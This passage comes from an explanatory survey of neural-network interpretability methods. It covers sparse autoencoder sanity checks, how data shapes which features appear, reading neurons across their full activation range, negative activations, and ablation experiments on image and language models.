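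Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and put the randomness into the SAE. One version froze the encoder (the weights that determine when each feature fires) at random values, and another froze the decoder (the features' directions). A third let the decoder's directions move, but kept each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

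The SAE with the frozen encoder closely resembles the random directions in BERT. Each feature projects the model's activations onto a random direction and fires only when the projection is high, so its activating inputs are in effect a long list of the inputs that score highest along that direction.

On layer-12 activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close on a test of whether a few features can identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on a test of targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

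The third version is less restricted than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to the start, so training could still change these features substantially. The third version's good scores are therefore weaker evidence against the metrics than good scores from a fully frozen component.

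### How many features a corpus activates

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known concepts, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four recovered mostly the frequent concepts. If SAEs behave like this on real models, the text used to train an SAE affects which features it learns, and the text used to study it then affects which of those features researchers can see.

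In Paulo and colleagues' measurements over 10 million tokens, the shares of silent and rare features changed with the corpus, passage length and SAE size. Both SAEs in the table were trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B.

| Corpus | Passage length | Features in the SAE | Never active | Rarely active (about 200 times at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 131,000 | 15% | 30% |
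| RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 131,000 | 5% | – |
| The Pile | 256 tokens | 131,000 | 1% | 15% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 16,000 | – | about 10% |

Switching from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile, which is closer to the text these SAEs were trained on, reduces the number of silent features in the larger SAE from roughly 20,000 to 1,300. A researcher who had used only RedPajama-v2 might have concluded that the additional silent features were dead. Longer passages also reduce the number, presumably because some features depend on text more than 256 tokens back. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE has more rare features because it learned more features specific to its training data.

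For rare features, the corpus can matter more than the sampling scheme. The top forty examples make up a fifth of the activations of a feature that fires 200 times, but only 0.04% of the activations of one that fires 100,000 times. If a feature has just forty activating examples, top-activating, random and quantile sampling all return the same forty, and learning more about the feature requires finding more text on which it fires.

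### Training data and the features that recur

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the earlier stage, when the SAE is trained. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same.

They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The table gives the percentage of shared features for ReLU SAEs, the standard type, and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations in each batch of inputs.

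| Language model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

In every case, more features recurred when there was more data, but over half of the features still had no close match even at 50 million tokens. The usual quality scores were poor indicators of recurrence. Reconstruction was already near the reference level at 5 million tokens, and description scores sometimes fell as the data increased.

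The results look better under a looser comparison, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings give a feature the same partner. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAE at 5 million tokens, this was true of 67% of features. But partners can have unrelated meanings. In one moderately aligned pair from a Gemma ReLU SAE, the small-data feature responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

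Two of the three example feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues present have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, so some of the agreement may come from the shared starting weights rather than the data.

It's also unclear how many features would match if both SAEs were trained on the full 500 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a small-data SAE and a full-data SAE converge to the same features as data grows, but they assume that a single best set of features exists and that training finds it, and real SAEs may not satisfy either condition.

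The choice of training data mattered even when the amount was equal. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation vector furthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling led to higher description scores in 79% of matched comparisons, while random selection generally gave better reconstruction. For one Qwen3-8B SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the description score was 0.878 with farthest-point sampling and 0.852 with random selection. Reconstruction preserved 0.968 of the language model's predictive performance with farthest-point sampling and 0.984 with random selection.

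Farthest-point sampling favors extreme activation vectors. At 5 million tokens from Gemma, the vectors it chose were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream, whereas random selection left the average unchanged. This resembles the Quora result, where the most isolated sentences filled nearly half the places in the top lists. An SAE trained on unusual vectors may learn features that are easier to describe but account for less of what the model does on ordinary text. Since SAEs with random parts can score almost as well as trained ones, the higher description scores don't show that farthest-point sampling recovers more of the model's own concepts.

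## Reading single units across their whole activation range

A unit's top-activating examples can look coherent yet have little to do with what the unit represents, so the next step is to read the rest of its activation range. Researchers who work on image networks have done this for years. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) displayed images from several activation levels, including negative ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) shows examples at varying activation levels for features that SAEs learned from an image network.

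As with the constructed unit's weak firings, a different kind of input lower in the activation range could reflect a second function, a broader version of the first, or interference. A chart alone is rarely enough to tell which.

### A neuron that detects curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) closely studied one neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They argue that the neuron detects curves of a particular orientation. Its last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so they examined the value before the ReLU. This value averages about −200, and the neuron fires in only 11% of cases. When it does fire, strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

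To see what the neuron responds to at each level, they drew images at random from different parts of the range:

| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves close to the preferred shape and orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, with some curves about 45° off |
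| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation |

Cammarata also labeled over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each 100-wide bin of activation values, which is interval sampling extended to negative activations. His four labels (curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated) fell into fairly distinct activation ranges.

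The weak examples look like poor versions of the strong ones, and an experiment with drawings supports this. Cammarata and colleagues drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from an angle into a smooth arc, and the neuron fired more strongly as the shapes became rounder. If the neuron were responding to angles as a second concept, we would expect it to fire strongly for clear angles and clear curves, and less strongly for the shapes in between.

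Some images activated the neuron even though Cammarata saw no curve in them. To find out why, the researchers traced the activation back to the previous layer. The neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs plus a constant, so multiplying each output by its weight gives its exact contribution. Pictures generated from these contributions revealed subtle curves in many of the images. Many images at the top of the activation range are clocks, and the pictures help show that the neuron is responding to the curves in them. Someone still has to interpret the pictures, and Cammarata reported that after hundreds of images he could no longer tell faint curves from visual illusions.

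It is hard to say how much of the neuron's activity the curves account for. Suppose 0.1% of images activate it strongly and all of them show curves. If the labeler mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the 89% of images that don't activate it, the mistakes outnumber the strongly activating curves by nearly nine to one. Cammarata and colleagues therefore did not report what share of curves activate the neuron, which would be the precision of the description "curves".

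Instead, they weighted each activation level by its size and frequency. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the neuron's total activation. They attribute the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may be right, but all four labels describe how an image relates to curves, so images with any second theme would have been labeled "unrelated". The lack of any other apparent theme in the images drawn from each level is better evidence against a second function.

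### People, moods and regions in CLIP

The curve neuron is early in its network, where concepts are simple. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) labeled more than 1,500 images to study three neurons near the end of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each neuron, they collected images that activated it to different degrees, sorted them into categories they devised, and estimated the share of each category at each activation level. The labeler could not see the activations for two of the three neurons, the mental-illness neuron and the Africa neuron.

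The third neuron responds to Donald Trump. Among images that activate it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% relate to him. Photographs of people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activate it less. Goh and colleagues also collected photographs of public figures speaking at a microphone, and found that the neuron's response roughly matched how closely people associate each figure with Trump. The neuron seems to represent a single concept, and to respond less to images that are less closely related to it.

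The mental-illness neuron responds most strongly to words such as "depression" and "therapy". It responds less strongly to images of drugs, sad or stressed faces, and the names of negative emotions. These weaker responses seem to be useful to the model, because the neuron combines with others to represent emotions in captions. Goh and colleagues found similar secondary roles in other neurons. One that responds mainly to jails helps represent "persecuted", and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps represent "curious".

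The Africa neuron shows the sharpest change across its activation range. Its strongest activations are for flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength activations, which are much more common, are mostly for the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Anyone checking the model for bias would need to look at the medium range.

Goh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but present in every picture of a person, whereas flags are strong evidence but rare. A single concept could therefore produce two distinct groups of images. If the activation equals the natural logarithm of the factor by which a cue raises the odds that an image is about East Africa, a cue that raises the odds eightfold would give an activation of 2.1, and one that raises them a thousandfold would give 6.9. If this explanation is right, other weak cues, such as clothing or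 wildlife, should also produce medium activations. If only ethnicity does, the neuron is more likely to have a second function.

Weak responses can also be accidental. Many CLIP neurons fire weakly for part of a world map. For example, an entrepreneurship neuron fires for California, and a cold neuron fires for the Arctic. Goh and colleagues recommend checking whether such a neuron fires for the same region on several different maps, and for the names of its cities or countries. This check rules out a response to some quirk of one map. Passing it shows that the neuron does respond to the region, but not that it treats the region as a separate concept, since California and entrepreneurship are related.

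### Linear explanations

Charts like these require hundreds of hand labels per neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) automates the work for image networks. It was partly motivated by an intervention experiment in which the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of 50,000, accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect on the network's output.

They predict a neuron's activation on image x with a weighted sum,

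s(x) = Σ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x),

where P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that the image contains concept cᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight of that concept. The fitting procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the probability of every concept in every image. One version of the method uses the dataset's labels and the broader categories they belong to. The other uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and calibrates its scores against known labels.
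2. Average the neuron's activation over all positions in each image. Use 70% of the images for fitting, 10% for selecting concepts and 20% for testing.
3. Fit weights for all concepts at once by minimizing the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero.
4. Build a short list of concepts one at a time. At each step, try the ten unused concepts with the largest weights from step 3, and keep the one that gives the best correlation with the real activations. Stop at ten concepts, or when the best addition raises the correlation by less than 0.02.
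5. Refit the weights of the chosen concepts without the penalty.

Since the error in step 3 covers all the images used for fitting, weak activations affect the result as well as strong ones.

The explanation for neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has a 90% chance of containing skis, a 10% chance of containing a sled and no chance of containing a snowmobile, these three terms give a predicted activation of 2.34 + 0.20 = 2.54.

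Oikarinen and Weng also divide the range between zero and a neuron's maximum activation into eight buckets of equal width, and plot the share of images in each bucket that belong to each class. They don't use the buckets in the fitting, and the upper buckets contain far fewer images. For neuron 136, snow and skiing dominate the top buckets, and dog-like animals appear at lower activations. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but the type of bird changes.

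The birds look like variations on one concept. Oikarinen and Weng treat snow and dogs as two distinct roles, but the chart alone doesn't establish this. About 12% of the classes in ImageNet, the dataset they used, are dog breeds, so a bucket of randomly chosen images would contain many dogs. The share of dogs is informative only to the extent that it exceeds 12%. Dogs also pull sleds, so the neuron might respond weakly to some dogs because of their association with snow.

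One could test this by comparing huskies with breeds that people rarely photograph in snow. If a pug on a sofa activates the neuron about as much as a husky on a trail, the neuron is responding to dogs and not to hints of snow. This comparison can't rule out that the response is interference from a direction that represents dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng compared the method with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, three earlier methods that describe only a neuron's strongest activations. On 10,000 held-out images, they computed the simulation score (a correlation, as before) and an ablation score, which measures how well the network works when the predicted activations replace the real ones. The ablation score is 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation, and 1 if they are perfect. The table gives averages over the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50.

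| Method | Activations described | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Top 0.5% of positions | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | Top 15 images | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Top 100 images | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation, dataset labels | All | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | All | 0.377 | 0.073 |

Linear explanations clearly do better, but they have other advantages besides using the whole activation range. They use four to five concepts per neuron on average, while the other methods use one description each, and the fitting directly improves the quantity that the correlation score measures. The extra concepts are probably not the main reason for the higher scores, because on the image transformer ViT-B/16, linear explanations averaged fewer than two concepts and still scored 0.32 to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. A cleaner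 test would compare linear explanations fitted to the whole range with ones fitted only to the top images.

The SigLIP version also benefits because a related SigLIP model makes the predictions used for scoring. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model to make those predictions, the SigLIP version's correlation fell to 0.296, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.173.

All the scores are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.377 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activation, so most of its behavior remains undescribed. Oikarinen and Weng think this is largely because many neurons have no simple description.

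### A separate formula for each range

A linear explanation gives one formula for all activation levels, while *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives each level a separate formula. It extends the method of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which describes a neuron with a logical formula such as "cat OR dog".

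The method needs images in which people have outlined and labeled the objects. It searches for the formula whose labeled area best matches the area where the neuron is active. It scores each match by dividing the overlap of the two areas by their union. Mu and Andreas considered only the top 0.5% of activations.

La Rosa and colleagues instead divide all the non-zero activations into five clusters using K-means, an algorithm that puts each value in the cluster with the nearest average. Because each activation is a single number, the clusters are intervals. Their boundaries depend on the data, so they have neither equal widths nor equal counts. The program then finds the best three-concept formula for each interval. Estimating the match before computing it reduces the search time from over an hour per neuron to under two minutes.

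In the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, the lowest interval usually produced formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred for many neurons. To check whether the neurons were really detecting colors, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, where it gave formulas of this kind at every activation level. The search evidently returns such formulas when a neuron's activations are unrelated to the labels. They call these activation ranges unspecialized. In total, 93% of the lowest intervals and 37% of the next ones were unspecialized, compared with at most 1% of the top three.

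This control is useful because someone reading examples by eye could easily have concluded that the neurons detect dark colors. It suggests that the weakest activations are mostly interference or other noise, though they could also reflect concepts that the labels don't include.

The matching score would have been misleading by itself because larger areas overlap more by chance. If an interval covers 35% of all positions and a formula covers 50%, they will score 0.26 by chance, whereas two areas that each cover 1% will score about 0.005. The average score of 0.09 in the highest interval is therefore much more informative than the 0.27 in the lowest. La Rosa and colleagues also report a better average score than Mu and Andreas's method (0.15 against 0.08), but they note that the two lowest intervals raise the average.

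Above the activation ranges where they are unspecialized, many neurons respond to general concepts at lower activations and specific ones at higher activations. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Other neurons respond to unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as neuron 368, whose formulas involve windmills, closets and amusement parks.

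A neuron whose strong and weak activations fall on different things does not always have two functions. La Rosa and colleagues observed that weaker activations often fall on the surroundings of the object that causes the stronger ones. A neuron that fires strongly on an airplane might fire weakly on the sky around it, and the search would then return "sky" for the lower interval. One could test this by removing the airplane from the image and checking whether the sky still activates the neuron.

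After inspecting the formulas of 128 neurons, La Rosa and colleagues classified about 85% as polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found from the strongest activations. These figures should be compared with care, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as having one meaning only if it had related concepts in all five intervals. If each interval independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of neurons would fail this test.

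Real intervals of the same neuron are not independent, and the judgments were subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge. Still, most of the increase could come from applying the test five times. It would be more informative to know how often two intervals have coherent but unrelated meanings.

### Segments of a language neuron's range

The strongest claim about activation levels in language models comes from a 2025 study by Haider and colleagues, which *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Haider and colleagues recorded neurons' activations on several text-classification datasets and concluded that a polysemantic neuron represents each concept in a different range of activations. They found that the activations for each concept follow a normal distribution, with little overlap between concepts.

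Even if this held generally, a researcher could not cut the range into segments and assume that each contains only one concept, because a segment can contain several concepts whose distributions overlap little. In the constructed unit from earlier, the distributions of A and B share less than 5% of their area, yet B causes about three quarters of the firings between 6 and 7 because B is much more common than A.

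Separate activation distributions for different classes of text don't prove that a neuron has several functions. Suppose a neuron responds to formal language, and a dataset contains legal documents, news and text messages. The three classes would have different average activations and could form three separate peaks in a histogram, even though the neuron has one function. One could test whether it has one function or three by varying the formality within each class. A neuron for formality should respond similarly to a legal text and a news story that are equally informal.

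Pichat and colleagues cite evidence that unrelated categories of tokens can overlap partly or even completely in a neuron's activations, so the activation range may not divide into neat segments. They propose that a neuron combines several overlapping categories from neurons in the previous layer, and that the inputs where these categories intersect form a more uniform group. If so, an input's activation would depend on how many of the categories it fits and how well. Inputs from different categories could then easily have the same activation, and dividing the range more finely would not separate them.

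### Negative activations

A top list never includes the inputs that push a unit furthest below zero. Whether this matters depends on what the network does with negative values. A ReLU turns both −1 and −200 into zero, so later layers receive the same value for both. The opposing curves that suppress the curve neuron therefore help explain how the network computes the neuron's response, but the neuron's output doesn't distinguish them from other inputs that leave it below zero. Comparing the activations on such inputs with the neuron's average is also useful, since −200 is an ordinary value for this neuron.

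Negative activations can have a recognizable theme. The mental-illness neuron in CLIP is most negative for exercise, sports and music events. The Trump neuron's most negative images include certain musicians, video games, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues had only four images in the category for black and gay rights, so they collected twenty more from web searches without looking at the activations first. The activations for these images were roughly three to six standard deviations below zero, which makes a fluke unlikely. The Africa neuron is strongly negative for weapons. Goh and colleagues speculate that this is because Ghana, the country name it responds to most, is relatively peaceful, but they report no similar follow-up.

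La Rosa and colleagues report a more systematic result for a layer without a ReLU in DenseNet-161, another image classifier. The shares of unspecialized ranges were 5%, 60%, 95%, 30% and 5%, from the most negative interval to the most positive. By this measure, strongly negative activations are as specific as strongly positive ones, and activations near zero are uninformative.

Neurons in language models often output negative values. GPT-2's activation function allows outputs down to about −0.17. Many newer models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, so it can be strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effect on later layers, so a neuron that makes certain next tokens more likely at one end of its range can make them less likely at the other.

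Superposition can also make one neuron represent two opposing concepts with opposite signs, which Pichat and colleagues call an antipodal pair. The top examples would show only one of the concepts, however large the corpus. Ranking inputs by absolute activation would mix the two, so sampling the positive and negative sides separately is better. A standard SAE avoids the problem because its activations can't be negative, so it has to use two features for such a pair, each with its own top examples.

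## Interventions on strong and weak activations

Examples from the middle of a neuron's activation range often differ from those that activate it most strongly, but this matters little if the network doesn't use the weaker activations. To test whether it does, researchers change activations while the network runs and measure how its output changes. The simplest change is ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, either on every input or only when the activation lies in a chosen range.

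### How a neuron's effect is spread over images

In the 2024 paper that introduced linear explanations, Oikarinen and Weng ablated the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded the effect on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They define the impact of neuron k on image x as

Iₖ(x) = ½ [ΔAccₖ(x) − ΔLₖ(x)].

ΔAccₖ(x) starts as +1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, −1 if it does so only without the neuron, and 0 otherwise. This value is then divided by the number of images that the intact network classifies correctly. ΔLₖ(x) is the loss on the image with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. The loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. A positive impact means that the neuron helps on that image.

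Suppose the intact network classifies 38,000 images correctly with a total loss of 48,000, and ablating a neuron raises the loss on one image from 0.6 to 0.8. The impact is about 2 millionths if the network still classifies the image correctly, and about 15 millionths if it no longer does. The impact can therefore be large for images that the network barely classifies correctly, even if the neuron's activation on them is ordinary.

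Top Impact is the share of a neuron's total impact that comes from the fraction β of images that activate it most:

TIₖ(β) = (Σ |Iₖ(x)| over the top β of images) / (Σ |Iₖ(x)| over all images).

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. The table gives its average over the neurons in each part of ResNet-50.

| Most activating images | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | All neurons |
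|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.57% | 1.37% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Strong activations have more impact per image, especially late in the network. In the last block, the top 100 images each have about ten times the average impact, and those in the bottom half about 0.3 times. But the 25,000 images in the bottom half together account for 15% of the impact, compared with 2% for the top 100. In the first layer, an image's rank makes little difference to its impact.

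The 2% figure is a weaker objection to top lists than it seems, because the top 100 images would each need 250 times the average impact to supply half of the total together. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the neuron's behavior a description based on those images would fit. For example, someone who saw only the top images for neuron 140, the bird neuron, would write the description "birds", which fits images throughout the neuron's activation range.

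Top Impact also counts meaningless changes. Because it uses absolute values, an image on which the neuron hurts adds as much as one on which it helps, so the small, haphazard effects of interference add up instead of canceling. Zero can also be an unusual value for a neuron. If its activation averages 0.5, setting it to zero disturbs the network even on ordinary images. Replacing the activation with its average, as Oikarinen and Weng do for the baseline of their ablation score, would have almost no effect on ordinary images and would shift the measured impact toward both ends of the activation range.

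La Rosa and colleagues instead masked one activation interval at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. From lowest to highest, masking each of the five intervals changed 9.7%, 12.9%, 12.3%, 11.6% and 13.8% of predictions. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, as many as masking the second-lowest interval. That interval presumably covers far more activations, so the effect per activation must be much larger for the strongest ones.

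The paper concludes that the network uses the whole range of activations. But intervening on the lowest intervals changed nearly 10% of predictions even though 93% of those intervals were unspecialized, so an activation can affect the output without representing anything recognizable.

### Ablating one range of activation

If different ranges of activation have different functions, ablating one range should remove one function and spare the others. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models that classify text. Three of their datasets cover news topics (AG-News, four classes), emotions (six classes) and types of encyclopedia article (DBPedia, fourteen classes). They treated each class as a concept. They fine-tuned the BERT and GPT-2 models for these tasks, but gave Llama-3.2-3B only a few labeled examples in its prompt.

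What they call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, near the end of the model. These are more like the BERT coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied than like neurons in an MLP layer. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on labeled texts and record every coordinate at the position from which the model predicts the class.
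2. For the class to be removed (the target), rank the coordinates by their average absolute value. Keep the top 50% for BERT and GPT-2, or the top 30% for Llama.
3. For each of these coordinates, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the target's texts. Assign the target the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, which covers 98.8% of a normal distribution.
4. On new texts of any class, set a coordinate to zero whenever its value falls inside that range.

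For comparison, they set the same coordinates to zero on every text, whatever their values.

The choice of range assumes that a coordinate's values for one class are roughly normal. In Llama, at least 91% of coordinates passed a test that lets the cumulative curve differ from a normal one by up to 0.1. That test is lenient, since even a flat distribution would pass it, with a difference of only 0.06. However, the average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, closer to the normal value of 3 than to the flat distribution's 1.8.

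Each coordinate is a sum of contributions from many earlier components, and such sums tend to be roughly normal along any direction. The shape of a coordinate's distribution is therefore not evidence that coordinates are special. In MLP neurons, by contrast, Shabalin and Piotrowski found activations sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails on both sides.

The claim depends much more on whether the classes overlap. Haider and colleagues compared the value distributions of every pair of classes. The table lists the share of comparisons with more than 50% overlap, then the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each intervention.

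| Model | Dataset | Overlap above 50% | Target, all values | Target, range only | Other classes, all values | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG-News | 28% | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT | Emotions | 26% | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT | DBPedia | 8% | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 50% | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 52% | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
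| GPT-2 | DBPedia | 20% | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama | AG-News | 56% | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama | Emotions | 76% | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama | DBPedia | 48% | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Ablating only the range of activation values removes the target class about as well as ablating every value, and it does less damage to the other classes in GPT-2 and Llama. In BERT, neither intervention lowers accuracy on the other classes, but ablating only the range preserves more of the model's confidence. On examples from the other classes in the emotions data, the probability that BERT gives the correct class falls by 7 points with range ablation and by 27 with full ablation.

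Range ablation also harms general language ability less than full ablation does. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, rises from 7.0 to about 8 with range ablation and to about 12 with full ablation. The gap persists when the intervention replaces values with an average or shrinks them instead of zeroing them.

But the similar losses on the target are almost guaranteed, because the range contains nearly all of the target's values and so the two interventions do nearly the same thing to its texts. Only the damage to other classes tests the claim. This damage is severe in Llama, where removing one type of encyclopedia article lowers scores on the other types by an average of 66 points.

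Overlap between classes helps explain why. Suppose another class's activations have the same spread as the target's but a mean 2σ higher. The two distributions share only 32% of their area, but 69% of the other class's values fall inside the target's range. That share falls to 7% when the means are 4σ apart. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that partial overlap prevents the method from fully separating concepts, but they describe the overlap as "minimal" in their abstract, which fits BERT much better than Llama.

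The intervention can still be selective because it covers hundreds of coordinates. In the 2σ example, it zeroes about 99% of the selected coordinates on a target text but only 69% on a text from the other class. The remaining 31% may be enough for the model to recognize that class. The result is therefore evidence about a large group of coordinates and doesn't show what any one coordinate does in a particular range.

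Range ablation is also a milder intervention because it changes fewer values. A useful control would zero the same number of values in the same coordinates, but choose them without regard to the target's range. If this did as little damage to the other classes, the position of the range would not explain the benefit. In tests on all twelve layers of GPT-2 with the emotions data, range ablation did less average damage to other classes in eleven layers but, despite being milder, did more in layer 10 (23 points against 14).

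Widening the range gradually gives a better idea of where the trade-off lies. For GPT-2 on AG-News, accuracy on the target stopped falling once the range reached 2.4σ on either side of the mean. Accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93% up to 2.7σ, then fell to 88% at 4.5σ. In this case, a wider range did only additional harm. (The target's accuracy leveled off at 61%, so the erasure was much weaker than in the main comparison.)

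Even a clean separation between classes wouldn't show that a neuron has several functions, as the earlier example of a neuron for formal language illustrates. Some of Haider and colleagues' texts also fit a single gradual scale. For one Llama coordinate, the science and technology stories with average values are about computer chips. Those near the top are about topics like subscription prices and a phone company's shares, and those near the bottom include stories about mice that run marathons and soldiers voting by email. The coordinate might place stories on a scale with business at one end, instead of having a separate range for technology.

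In a smaller experiment with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, ablating a learned feature only when its activation fell within a certain range again harmed the target class about as much as ablating the whole feature, and harmed other classes less. Haider and colleagues take this as a sign that the features mix related concepts, but the same objection applies, since a feature with one meaning could also respond to related classes at different strengths.

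### Keeping only the most active neurons

Another approach is to remove the weak activations everywhere and check whether the model still works. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with the MLP layers of several language models. For each token, they kept the k neurons with the largest absolute activations and set the rest to zero, using values of k from 32 to 128. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so k = 64 keeps fewer than 1% of them.

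If y is the output of a pruned layer, they replace it with

ŷ = Wy + b,

where W is a matrix and b is a constant vector, both the same for every token. W starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They then train W and b on web text, partly to reproduce the layer's original output and partly to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones.

They measure success in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained is the error in the layer's output, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always giving the average output. KL divergence measures how far the new next-token probabilities q are from the original probabilities p:

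KL = Σ p log(p/q).

The pruned neurons perform badly without the trained map. In Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence is high and the unexplained fraction exceeds 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is probably because Gemma 3 normalizes each MLP layer's output. Normalization would scale up an output that pruning has made too small, along with its errors. The map can learn to correct for this.

With the map, the pruned neurons have a lower KL divergence than transcoders across the models tested, but they reproduce the layer's output less accurately. Adding more trained terms, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, reduces this reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce is irrelevant to the model's behavior.

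But the comparison may favor the neurons. Their map has about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, and it is trained directly to reduce the KL divergence, which transcoder training usually does not target. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same kind of map and the same training. The neurons might still perform better, but probably by a smaller margin.

The result shows that the strongest activations for each token contain most of the information that the model needs from these layers. It doesn't show that weak activations do nothing in the original model, because the constant b can supply their average contribution and W can restore any part that is predictable from the strong activations.

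The activations that survive pruning differ from those on a top list because pruning selects the top neurons for each token, while a top list selects the top tokens for one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski count positive and negative activations separately, which gives Gemma 3 4B 20,480 units per layer. With k = 64, the average unit survives pruning on 0.3% of tokens, or about 31,000 in a sample of 10 million. A list of the unit's top forty examples would show about 0.13% of those tokens.

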